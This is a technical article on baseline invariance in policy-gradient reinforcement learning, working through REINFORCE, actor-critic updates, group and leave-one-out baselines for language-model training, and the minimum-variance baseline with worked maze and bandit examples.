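# Baseline invariance of policy gradients and the reward information an actor receives

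## Policies, values and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of examples of correct behaviour. Engineers have used it to build programs that play video games and control robots, and to fine-tune large language models. Many of its methods are policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the parameters of a decision rule in a direction that raises the expected score. Subtracting from the score any quantity that depends only on the situation, and not on the action taken in it, leaves the average adjustment unchanged. This property, called baseline invariance, allows engineers to reduce noise in training. It also bears on how much information about reward reaches the part of the program that chooses the actions.

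### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent (the program being trained) is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. It then receives a number rₜ, the reward, and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with a probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that the environment determines. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

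A small example can illustrate all the definitions. An agent stands at a junction in a maze (the state) and can go left or right (the actions). Going right gives an immediate reward of 4 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Going left gives no immediate reward but leads into a corridor, where the next step gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

The policy, or actor, is the function π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is now usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Suppose the current policy has π(left) = 0.8 and π(right) = 0.2 at the junction.

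The return is the sum of rewards from a given step on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, going left gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right gives 4.

Three kinds of average return follow, and Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets them out in essentially this form. The state value is the expected return from a state when the policy picks every action:

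V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

At the junction it is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. The action value is the expected return when the first action is a given one and the policy picks the rest:

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here Q(left) = 9 and Q(right) = 4. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

So going left has an advantage of +1 and going right an advantage of −4. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, always sum to zero (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0) because V is the average of Q under those probabilities. An advantage is therefore relative to the current policy. If the agent always went left, V would rise to 9 and the advantage of going left would fall to zero, although the maze and its rewards had not changed.

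The Bellman equation links values at neighbouring steps, Q(s,a) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)], where the expectation is over what the environment does after action a. The corridor has a value of 10, so Q(left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, as before.

### The softmax policy and its score function

When the actions form a finite list, the network's last layer usually produces one number per action, the logit h(s,a), and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

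π(a|s) = exp h(s,a) / Σ_b exp h(s,b)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b. A logit is not an estimate of reward. Adding 1,000 to every logit in a state doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, because the common factor e^1000 cancels from the numerator and denominator. At the junction, if the left logit exceeds the right one by log 4 (about 1.39), the probabilities of going left and right are 0.8 and 0.2.

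Policy-gradient training relies on the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action with respect to the policy's parameters. For a softmax it takes a simple form. The logarithm of the formula above is

log π(a|s) = h(s,a) − log Σ_b exp h(s,b)

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some action i. The first term contributes 1 if i is the sampled action and 0 otherwise. The second contributes −exp h(s,i) / Σ_b exp h(s,b), which is −π(i|s). Collecting the results for all the actions gives

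score with respect to the logits = (one-hot vector of the sampled action) − (vector of action probabilities)

where a one-hot vector has a 1 in the position of the sampled action and 0 everywhere else. If the agent goes left at the junction, the score is (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.2) = (0.2, −0.2). If it goes right, the score is (0, 1) − (0.8, 0.2) = (−0.8, 0.8). A step along the score makes the sampled action more likely and the others less likely, and the step is larger when the action was a surprise.

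The chain rule extends this gradient from the logits to the network's weights by multiplying each component by the gradient of the corresponding logit. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) derives the score (y − p)x for a single unit with two outputs, 0 and 1, where y is the output, p is the probability of a 1 and x is the input. The factor y − p is the same difference between the actual and expected output.

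### From expected return to REINFORCE

The aim of training is to raise J(θ), the expected return from the start of an episode. Write τ for a whole trajectory of states and actions, p(τ) for its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) for its return. Then J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ_τ ∇p(τ) R(τ)

As it stands this is awkward to estimate. An agent can sample trajectories in proportion to p(τ), but ∇p(τ) is not a probability, so the sum is not an average over samples. The log-derivative identity repairs this. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, the chain rule gives ∇ log p = ∇p / p, or

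∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇ log p(τ)

Substituting, ∇J = E[R(τ) ∇ log p(τ)], which is an ordinary average.

The probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting state, then for each step the policy's probability of the action times the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. Everything about the environment vanishes on differentiation, which is why the method needs no model of how the environment works:

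∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

In this formula the return of the whole episode multiplies the score at every step, including steps that came after most of the reward was already in hand. Those earlier rewards can go. Take a reward rₖ from a step k before t, and consider the product rₖ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ). Once the history up to sₜ is fixed, rₖ is a constant. The average of the score over the action still to come is

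Σ_a π(a|sₜ) ∇ log π(a|sₜ) = Σ_a ∇π(a|sₜ) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. So the product averages to zero. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the cancellation by the fact that a reward cannot depend on later actions. That fact is what makes rₖ a constant, and the zero average of the score does the rest. If the agent had picked up a reward of 50 on its way to the junction, the 50 would push the left logit by 50 × 0.2 in the 80% of cases where it goes left and by 50 × (−0.8) in the other 20%. The two contributions cancel exactly.

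What remains at step t is the discounted reward from t onward, which equals γᵗGₜ when measured from the start of the episode. The resulting update, with a step size α, is REINFORCE:

θ ← θ + α Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Williams coined the name REINFORCE as an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the characteristic eligibility is the score, and the offset is a baseline subtracted from the reward, so the method included baselines from the beginning. Williams proved that, with the same step size for all parameters, the average update equals the step size times the gradient of expected reward. The proof mainly addressed tasks with immediate reward. Its extension to episodes assumed a single reward at the end, so there were no earlier rewards to discard.

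That guarantee holds only on average, and single updates can point the wrong way. If the agent went left at the junction, the return of 9 pushes the left logit up by 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 (times the step size). If it went right, the return of 4 pushes the left logit down by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, even though right is the worse choice. Because both returns are positive, each update makes the sampled action more likely. Left gains on average only because the agent samples it more often and its return is larger, which gives an average push of 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 3.2 = +0.8. With few samples, noise can easily outweigh a push of that size.

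### The policy gradient theorem

REINFORCE averages over whole trajectories. The policy gradient theorem expresses the same gradient state by state, which makes it much easier to see what the policy is being compared on. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave it in this form:

∇J = Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

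The weight ρ(s) is the discounted state visitation, Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), where Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. States that the agent reaches often and early count for more. In a task that never ends, the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), and some authors divide by that total and put the constant in front.

The proof starts from V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s,a). By the product rule,

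∇V(s) = Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)

By the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s'. Neither the reward nor the transition probabilities depend on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the expected ∇V(s'). Substituting the same expression for ∇V(s'), and then for the gradient at each later state, moves the remaining ∇V term one step further into the future each time. The result is a sum of Σ_a Q∇π over every state the policy can reach, with each state weighted by ρ(s), the discounted probability of reaching it.

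Sutton and colleagues stress that the policy gradient does not contain the derivative of ρ, even though a change to the policy also changes which states the agent visits. That derivative would be very hard to estimate. It is not needed because Q already includes the consequences of ending up in different states.

Replacing ∇π with π∇ log π turns the inner sum into an average over sampled actions, which recovers the REINFORCE form with Q in place of the sampled return. The average is over states and actions from the current policy, and training on such data is called on-policy. Off-policy training uses data from another policy, such as an older version of the same agent, and requires corrections. The discount factor γᵗ belongs in the update, but some implementations omit it. Murphy includes it in the pseudocode for REINFORCE but not in that for a batch actor-critic. Omitting it gives late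 states more weight than they have in the theorem, though the comparison between actions within each state keeps the same form.

### Actor and critic

Plain REINFORCE is slow. Sutton and colleagues remarked that it learns much more slowly than methods with a learned value function, and described such a function as apparently essential for rapid learning. An actor-critic agent adds one. It has two parts:

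- The actor takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action.
- The critic takes in the same state and outputs a single number, V̂(s), its estimate of the return from there.

In the simplest version the agent takes one step and forms a target from the reward it received and the critic's estimate for the next state:

yₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁)

Using the critic's own estimate in place of the rewards still to come is called bootstrapping; it reduces noise, at the price of error when the critic is wrong. At the end of an episode there is no next state and the target is the reward alone. The gap between target and estimate is the temporal-difference error:

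δₜ = yₜ − V̂(sₜ)

The critic's loss is the squared gap, δₜ², with the target held constant during differentiation. Minimising it pulls V̂(sₜ) toward the target. The actor's loss is −δₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ), with δₜ held constant. Descending that loss is the same as the step

θ ← θ + αδₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

apart from the factor γᵗ. The critic thus enters the actor's update as one number that multiplies the score. Its sign determines whether the sampled action becomes more or less likely, and its size scales the change.

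The quantity δ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. If the critic is exact, the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) after action a is Q(s,a) by the Bellman equation, and subtracting V(s) leaves A(s,a). An exact critic outputs 8 at the junction and 10 in the corridor. Going left gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = +1, and going right gives δ = 4 − 8 = −4. Both possible samples now push the left logit up, by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for left and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for right. The average push is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.8, the same as with plain REINFORCE.

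In practice, agents often use errors from more than one step. Generalised advantage estimation, a common choice, adds up the one-step errors from step t onward with shrinking weights, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is the one-step error when λ = 0 and the complete return minus V̂(sₜ) when λ = 1.

The actor and critic can be separate networks or a single network with two output heads. Training a shared network minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, so the critic's errors also change the layers the actor uses. With separate networks, the critic affects the actor only through the multiplier δₜ. An agent can discard its critic after training, since choosing an action requires only the actor.

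Sutton and colleagues noted that, to give the right gradient under this arrangement, a learned action-value function had to get the relative values of the actions right within each state, but "not the absolute value, nor the variation from state to state". Their remark concerns the critic, and it leaves open whether the actor learns from its update only which actions do better than others in the same state, or also how much return to expect from that state. Suppose both paths from the junction led to 100 more units of return. An exact critic would output 108 instead of 8, but the actor's multipliers would still be +1 and −4.

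## Why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

The number that the agent subtracts from the return need not be an accurate estimate of the state value for the average update to be correct. If the agent at the junction subtracts 1,000 from the complete return instead of 8, the average push on the left logit is 0.8 × (9 − 1,000) × 0.2 + 0.2 × (4 − 1,000) × (−0.8) = +0.8, the same as with nothing subtracted. The short proof relies on the score averaging to zero, which also allowed REINFORCE to discard the rewards that came before an action.

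### The proof

A baseline b(s) is a number that the agent subtracts from the return before the update, so that the multiplier becomes Gₜ − b(sₜ). Expectations are linear, so the average update splits into two parts:

E[(Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)] = E[Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)] − E[b(sₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The first part is the update without a baseline. It remains to show that the other part is zero. Fix the state at s, along with everything that happened before it. The only thing still random in b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) is the action, which the agent draws with probabilities π(a|s). The average over actions is

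Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s)

- = b(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s), because b(s) is the same number for every action and can move outside the sum
- = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0, by the same steps that gave the score its zero average: the probabilities always sum to one

The average is zero in every state, so it stays zero after averaging over states, however often the agent visits each one. The factor γᵗ doesn't change this, because it depends only on the time step.

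One natural choice of baseline is V(s). It may look suspect, because V(s) is itself an average over actions. Ng (2026), in *ESE 6510 Note 2*, a set of university course notes, answers this worry: once the average over actions has been taken, what is left is a function of the state alone. Putting b(s) = V(s) into the policy gradient theorem gives

∇J = Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a A(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The exact gradient therefore depends on Q only through the advantage. A state's value does not affect the comparison between actions in that state, but it does affect earlier comparisons because it contributes to the advantages of the actions that lead there, as the corridor's value does at the junction.

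The result also follows from a property of covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Because the score averages to zero in each state, the average product of return and score is their covariance. Han and Hu (2026) build their analysis of language-model training on this form in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Adding a constant to one of two variables never changes their covariance. In the policy gradient, the covariance measures how the return varies with the choice of action, and it is zero if every action in the state has the same expected return, however large that return is.

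### An example with three actions

In a one-step episode with a single state, a policy picks among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The actions give fixed rewards of 1, 2 and 4, respectively. The mean reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, and subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of −0.9, +0.1 and +2.1.

For a softmax, averaging the reward times the score gives a simple expression for the gradient with respect to each logit:

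∂J/∂h(i) = π(i) × (r(i) − mean reward)

The gradient is (0.5 × −0.9, 0.3 × 0.1, 0.2 × 2.1) = (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42). Adding 100 to every reward raises the mean to 101.9 but doesn't change any reward's difference from the mean, so the gradient stays the same.

The gradient depends on the sizes of the advantages, not only on their order. If the rewards were 1, 2 and 10, the actions would rank as before, but the mean reward would be 3.1 and the gradient would be (−1.05, −0.33, 1.38). The policy would become less likely to choose the middle action, whose reward was slightly above the mean before and is now below it. A policy gradient therefore carries more information than a ranking of the actions, but less than their absolute rewards.

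Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged but changes the individual updates. The table shows the update to each of the three logits after one sampled action, omitting the step size.

| Sampled action | Probability | Rewards 1, 2, 4, no baseline | Rewards 101, 102, 104, no baseline | Either set of rewards, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (50.5, −30.3, −20.2) | (−0.45, 0.27, 0.18) |
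| Second | 0.3 | (−1.0, 1.4, −0.4) | (−51.0, 71.4, −20.4) | (−0.05, 0.07, −0.02) |
| Third | 0.2 | (−2.0, −1.2, 3.2) | (−52.0, −31.2, 83.2) | (−1.05, −0.63, 1.68) |
| Average | | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) | (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) |
| Variance | | 3.88 | 6,492 | 0.64 |

The variance in the last row is the sum of the variances of the three components. It equals

E[(r − b)² × ‖score‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

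where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. For a softmax, the squared length of the score with respect to the logits is 1 − 2π(a) + Σ_b π(b)², which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, use as a cheap stand-in for the score of a whole language model. In the example it is 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98 for the three actions. Rarer actions have longer scores.

Because of this difference in variance, an agent with rewards above 100 and no baseline would have to average about 17,000 samples before the typical error in its gradient estimate was as small as the gradient itself, while an agent that subtracts the mean needs only two. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, but an agent that learns from few samples can still learn much faster with one baseline than with another.

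The invariance to baselines and the softmax's invariance to a constant added to every logit can both be read from one table, which gives the rate at which the probability of each action changes as each logit rises. The entry for action i and logit j is π(i)(1 − π(i)) if i = j and −π(i)π(j) otherwise:

| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
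| Probability of action 2 | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Probability of action 3 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

Each row sums to zero, so raising all three logits by the same amount changes no probability. Each column also sums to zero, because whatever probability one action gains, the others lose. The gradient for a logit is the sum of the entries in its column, each multiplied by the corresponding action's reward. For the first logit, this is 0.25 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 − 0.10 × 4 = −0.45. Adding a constant to every reward changes the gradient by that constant times the column sum, which is zero. Since the table is symmetric, its row sums equal its column sums, and either invariance implies the other. Baseline invariance is more general, however, because it holds for every differentiable policy, including those that don't use a softmax.

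The three components of the gradient also sum to zero, so a gradient step taken directly on the logits leaves their mean unchanged. In a network, updating weights that several logits share can still change that mean.

### What a baseline may depend on

The proof uses only the fact that b is the same whichever action the agent samples, which allows b to move outside the sum over actions. Williams stated this condition as independence between the baseline and a unit's output, given the weights and the unit's input. This means the baseline must carry no information about the sampled action beyond what the state provides.

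Many quantities meet this condition. The baseline can be random, such as the result of a coin toss. Each weight of the network can have its own baseline, as in Williams's formula. The baseline can also depend on the whole history up to the current step, which for a language model means the prompt and the tokens generated so far. A running average of past rewards is valid if it excludes the current reward. ReMax, a method for training language models, subtracts the reward of the greedy response, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable token. This baseline is valid because the prompt and the weights determine the greedy response before any sampling.

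A baseline that depends on what happens after the action usually fails. For example, an agent in the maze might subtract the value of the state it arrives in. Going left leads to the corridor, so the multiplier is 9 − 10 = −1. Going right ends the episode, where the value is 0, so the multiplier is 4 − 0 = 4. The average push on the left logit becomes 0.8 × (−1) × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × (−0.8) = −0.8, when it should be +0.8. The agent would learn to go right because the baseline penalises it for reaching a good state.

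Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting V̂(sₜ) from the complete return gives an unbiased gradient however poor the critic is. If the agent bootstraps, the gradient is in general biased unless the critic is exact, because V̂(sₜ₊₁) replaces real rewards and depends on the action just taken.

In the extreme case, the baseline equals the sample's own reward, so the multiplier is zero on every sample and the policy never changes. Many practical baselines include a little of the sample's own reward. Suppose a baseline gives that reward a fixed weight w and the rest of the baseline is independent of the action. The first part removes a fraction w of the expected gradient and the rest removes nothing, so the average update is (1 − w) times the correct one. The policy still moves in the right direction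 on average, but more slowly.

Independence is sufficient for an unbiased gradient, and the exact requirement is slightly weaker. The baseline contributes the average of b times the score, and for a softmax with freely adjustable logits the component for action i is

π(i) × (average of b when the agent samples i − overall average of b)

This is zero for every action only if b has the same average whichever action the agent samples, though the spread of b may vary with the action.

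The proof also assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions. If another policy chose them, the agent has to reweight each sample. Han and Hu show that the invariance can fail when the agent also caps these weights, as many implementations do.

### Baselines that depend on the action

If a baseline b(s,a) varies with the action, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, observe that it "cannot be pulled out of the sum over actions". What it removes from the gradient is

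Σ_a b(s,a) ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) b(s,a)

with b held fixed during differentiation. This is the gradient the policy would follow if b were the reward. An agent can use such a baseline, provided that it adds the missing term back:

update = (G − b(s,a)) ∇ log π(a|s) + ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) b(s,a)

In the three-action example, let the baseline be 0 for the first two actions and 3 for the third. Subtracting it leaves rewards of 1, 2 and 1, and the gradient becomes (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06), which lowers the probability of the third action, even though it is the best. The correction term is the gradient for rewards of 0, 0 and 3, or (−0.30, −0.18, 0.48). Adding the two gives the original gradient, (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42).

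Thomas and Brunskill get the same result by changing what the critic learns. Their critic is linear in the score, a form that Sutton and colleagues had shown to give the exact gradient when fitted to Q. If it instead learns the remainder Q(s,a) − b(s,a), and the agent adds b(s,a) back before multiplying by the score, the gradient is exact for any b. They suggest that b could come from an approximate model of the environment, perhaps one built from expert knowledge.

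These methods tailor the baseline to each action, which can in principle remove more noise. In the three-action example, setting b(s,a) = Q(s,a) makes the sampled part zero every time, as the own-reward baseline does, but the correction term now supplies the entire gradient without noise. To compute this term, the agent must already have the reward for every action, including those it didn't take.

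Several groups reported large gains from learned baselines of this kind, and Tucker and colleagues examined where those gains came from. They divided the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

- the noise from following only one of the possible futures after an action
- the noise from trying only one action in each state
- the noise from visiting only a limited number of states

The baseline affects only the noise from sampling a single action. On a simple point-steering task and on simulated robots, the noise from what happened after that action was much larger when the agent used complete discounted returns, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. Generalised advantage estimation reduced this later noise enough that a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one did no better than a learned baseline b(s) that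 depends only on the state.

That result conflicted with the earlier reports, so Tucker and colleagues read the published code for three of the methods. Each implementation departed from the unbiased formula in ways that introduced some bias but reduced variance. They found through experiments that these departures explained the reported success. The correction term is mathematically valid, but the evidence that it helps on standard benchmarks is weak. They found more to gain from improving the estimate of the ordinary state value.

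### Group means and leave-one-out means

Training a separate critic for a large language model is difficult and takes a lot of compute, so recent methods often estimate the baseline from samples. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G responses, and a grading program assigns each one a reward Rᵢ. These methods treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action, whose score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

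Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of this type, subtracts the mean reward of the group, R̄. That mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the independence condition. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead subtracts the mean of the other G − 1 rewards:

bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

The other responses to the same prompt are independent draws, so bᵢ carries no information about response i and the gradient is unbiased. The group mean gives the sample's own reward a weight of 1/G, so by the rule above it should shrink the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G. In fact it shrinks each update by that factor:

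Rᵢ − R̄ = Rᵢ − (1/G)Rᵢ − (1/G) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ = ((G − 1)/G) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 gives multipliers of 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the others. Subtracting the leave-one-out mean gives 1 and −1/3 instead. Each group-mean multiplier is therefore 3/4 of the leave-one-out multiplier. For a group of N responses, this factor is (N − 1)/N. It is zero for a group of one, where the group mean is the response's own reward and subtracting it leaves a multiplier of zero.

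Murphy gives the same algebra, and Han and Hu conclude that the two methods are practically equivalent, since a larger step size offsets the constant factor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, also advises readers to expect only a modest difference from leave-one-out. With 16 responses the factor is 15/16, which reduces the effective step size by about 6%. The equivalence requires the same group size for every prompt. If some prompts had 4 responses and others 16, using the group mean would give the smaller groups less influence than leave-one-out does.

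The invariance also requires that the rewards not be changed in any other way. The original GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a study of predictions about random yes-or-no events, finds that subtracting the mean alone gives an estimate proportional to the true advantage, but dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias that depends on the policy.

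A leave-one-out mean is a single number that the agent applies to every token of a response. It is a valid baseline at every token because the response's tokens did not influence the other responses. But it does not estimate V(s) at each token. Halfway through a response that has already gone wrong, V(s) may be close to zero while the baseline is still the average reward for the prompt.

Small groups make the baseline itself noisy. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, report that even industrial training often uses 16 responses per prompt or fewer. Their remedy is to mix two averages: the leave-one-out mean for the prompt and the mean reward of the other prompts in the batch. The weight on the other prompts is

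λ = ((n − 1)/n) × v/(s + v)

where n is the number of prompts, v is the noise variance of the prompt's own leave-one-out mean, and s is the variance of the true mean reward between prompts. Suppose there are 64 prompts with 4 responses each, half of all responses are correct, and the success rates of different prompts have a variance of 0.09. The average variance within a prompt is then 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so v = 0.16/3, or about 0.053, and λ is about 0.37. More than a third of the baseline for a prompt would come from other prompts.

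Such a baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's value, too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. The policy gradient is still unbiased because the mixture leaves out the response's own reward. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Zeng and colleagues found that the mixture gave lower gradient variance and better results than plain leave-one-out.

### The baseline with the least variance

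Researchers used baselines for years before they knew which one was best. Richard Sutton proposed reinforcement comparison, which subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, in 1984. Williams proved that baselines don't bias the gradient but found no reason in the analysis to prefer one to another. The absence of bias was not widely known. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 1998 analysis that reported a bias proportional to the gap between the chosen baseline and the average reward. The analysis was wrong because the constant of proportionality is a sum of average scores, which is zero. In 2000, Sutton and colleagues extended the invariance to any function of the state and suggested that in practice the baseline should "presumably" be the best available approximation of V.

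V is a good choice but seldom the best one. For a fixed state, the variance of the update depends on b only through

E[‖score‖² (G − b)²] = E[‖score‖² G²] − 2b E[‖score‖² G] + b² E[‖score‖²]

This is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

b* = E[‖score‖² G] / E[‖score‖²]

The best baseline, b*, is thus an average of returns weighted by the squared length of the score, whereas V is the unweighted average. Actions with long scores move the parameters furthest, so the variance is lower when the baseline is closer to their returns. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this baseline for policies that act on partial observations. They also showed that any other baseline increases the variance by its squared distance from b*, weighted by ‖score‖².

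In the three-action example, b* = 1.442/0.62, or about 2.33, compared with a mean of 1.9. The third action has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 0.32 in b*, which pulls the baseline toward its reward of 4. The variance for any baseline is approximately

0.53 + 0.62 × (b − 2.33)²

That gives 0.53 at the optimum, 0.64 for the mean and 3.88 for no baseline. For b = 5 it is about 4.96, so a badly chosen baseline can be worse than none.

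The gap between b* and V can be much wider. For a choice between two actions, Weaver and Tao cite an earlier result by Peter Dayan in which the probabilities change places:

b* = π(left) × G(right) + π(right) × G(left)

At the junction, the best baseline is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, while V is 8. With a baseline of 5, going left raises the left logit by (9 − 5) × 0.2 = 0.8, and going right raises it by (4 − 5) × (−0.8) = 0.8, so every sample gives the exact gradient. With a baseline of 8, going left raises it by 0.2 and going right by 3.2. These updates differ by a factor of 16, but their average, weighted by the probability of each action, is still 0.8. The average update is therefore the same under both baselines, even though the best baseline multiplies the left and right updates by +4 and −1 instead of the advantages, +1 and −4.

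V and b* are equal when the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the return. Weaver and Tao studied a related case, tasks that never end with a single constant baseline for all states. They found that the best constant approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In their experiment with a three-state system, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 and very close to the average at 0.99.

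Recent papers do not always distinguish the true value function from the baseline that minimises variance. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes them as the same. Zeng and colleagues more accurately call the value function a heuristic, popular because it is easy to approximate and removes much of the noise. Han and Hu argue that the difference matters for language models, because longer responses have score vectors with larger norms and length tends to correlate with reward.

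b* has been hard to use because computing exact score lengths requires a separate gradient computation for each sample. Li and colleagues avoid this with the softmax formula 1 − 2π(a) + Σ_b π(b)², which needs only the probabilities the model has already computed. At each token, they weight the group's returns by the sum of these lengths up to that point. In their experiments, training with 4 responses per prompt matched the performance of training with 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. Their practical version includes the response's own return in the baseline, with a weight that depends on the response. This introduces a small bias that, unlike the group mean's, does not simply rescale the expected gradient. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also weights by score length but removes that source of bias by leaving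 out the response's own reward. When all the scores have the same length, its baseline is the ordinary leave-one-out mean. For off-policy data, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives a version whose weights also depend on the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it.

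## Cases where the choice of baseline does change learning

Baseline invariance holds for the average update when actions are drawn from the current policy and returns consist of real rewards. In practice, an agent updates its policy after a limited number of samples, so noise affects the course of learning. It may also learn from actions that an older policy chose, or bootstrap by using the critic's estimate in place of later rewards. In each case, the absolute size of returns or value estimates can affect the actor.

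### Noise from sampling

Suppose the agent at the junction learns from complete returns, 9 for left and 4 for right. With no baseline, every update makes the sampled action more likely. With a baseline of 20, the multipliers are −11 and −16, so every update makes the sampled action less likely. The average push on the left logit is +0.8 in both cases, but the individual updates are very different. With a step size of 0.1, a single right turn raises the probability of going right from 20% to 32% without a baseline, and lowers it from 20% to 2% with a baseline of 20.

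These differences can accumulate because the agent draws its next action from the changed policy. Under a low baseline, a few unlucky right turns make further right turns more likely, and each of those raises the probability again, whereas under a high baseline each right turn makes the next less likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the self-reinforcing pattern committal behaviour and the self-correcting pattern non-committal. Adding 100 to every reward without changing the baseline has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 100, so an agent whose baseline doesn't follow its returns is sensitive to their absolute size.

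The baseline also affects the variance of the gradient. To control for this, Chung and colleagues compared the baselines b* + 0.5 and b* − 0.5, which give gradients of equal variance because they are equally far from the minimum-variance baseline b*. Any difference in learning between them must therefore have a cause other than variance.

Their main experiments use the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax with freely adjustable logits, the natural update changes only the logit of the sampled action a, by

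α(r(a) − b)/π(a)

Dividing by π(a) compensates for the agent sampling some actions less often than others. On average, the baseline lowers every logit by the same αb, which leaves the policy unchanged, so invariance holds here too.

Chung and colleagues tested the baselines on bandits, which are tasks with a single state and one-step episodes, and whose actions are known as arms. One bandit had three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy began with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, respectively, so it strongly favoured the worst arm. They ran the natural gradient 15 times with each baseline:

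- With b* − 0.5, the policy soon chose one arm almost every time, and in some runs it was the arm worth 0.7.
- With b* + 0.5, every run ended at the best arm, and the paths stayed close to the path of the exact gradient.
- With b* itself, some runs still settled on the second-best arm.
- With the state value V as the baseline, every run headed for the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler bandit with two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the multiplier on the update (reward minus baseline) is 2 for the better arm and 1 for the worse arm, so even a reward of 0 reinforces the arm that produced it. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5% of runs settled on the worse arm at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

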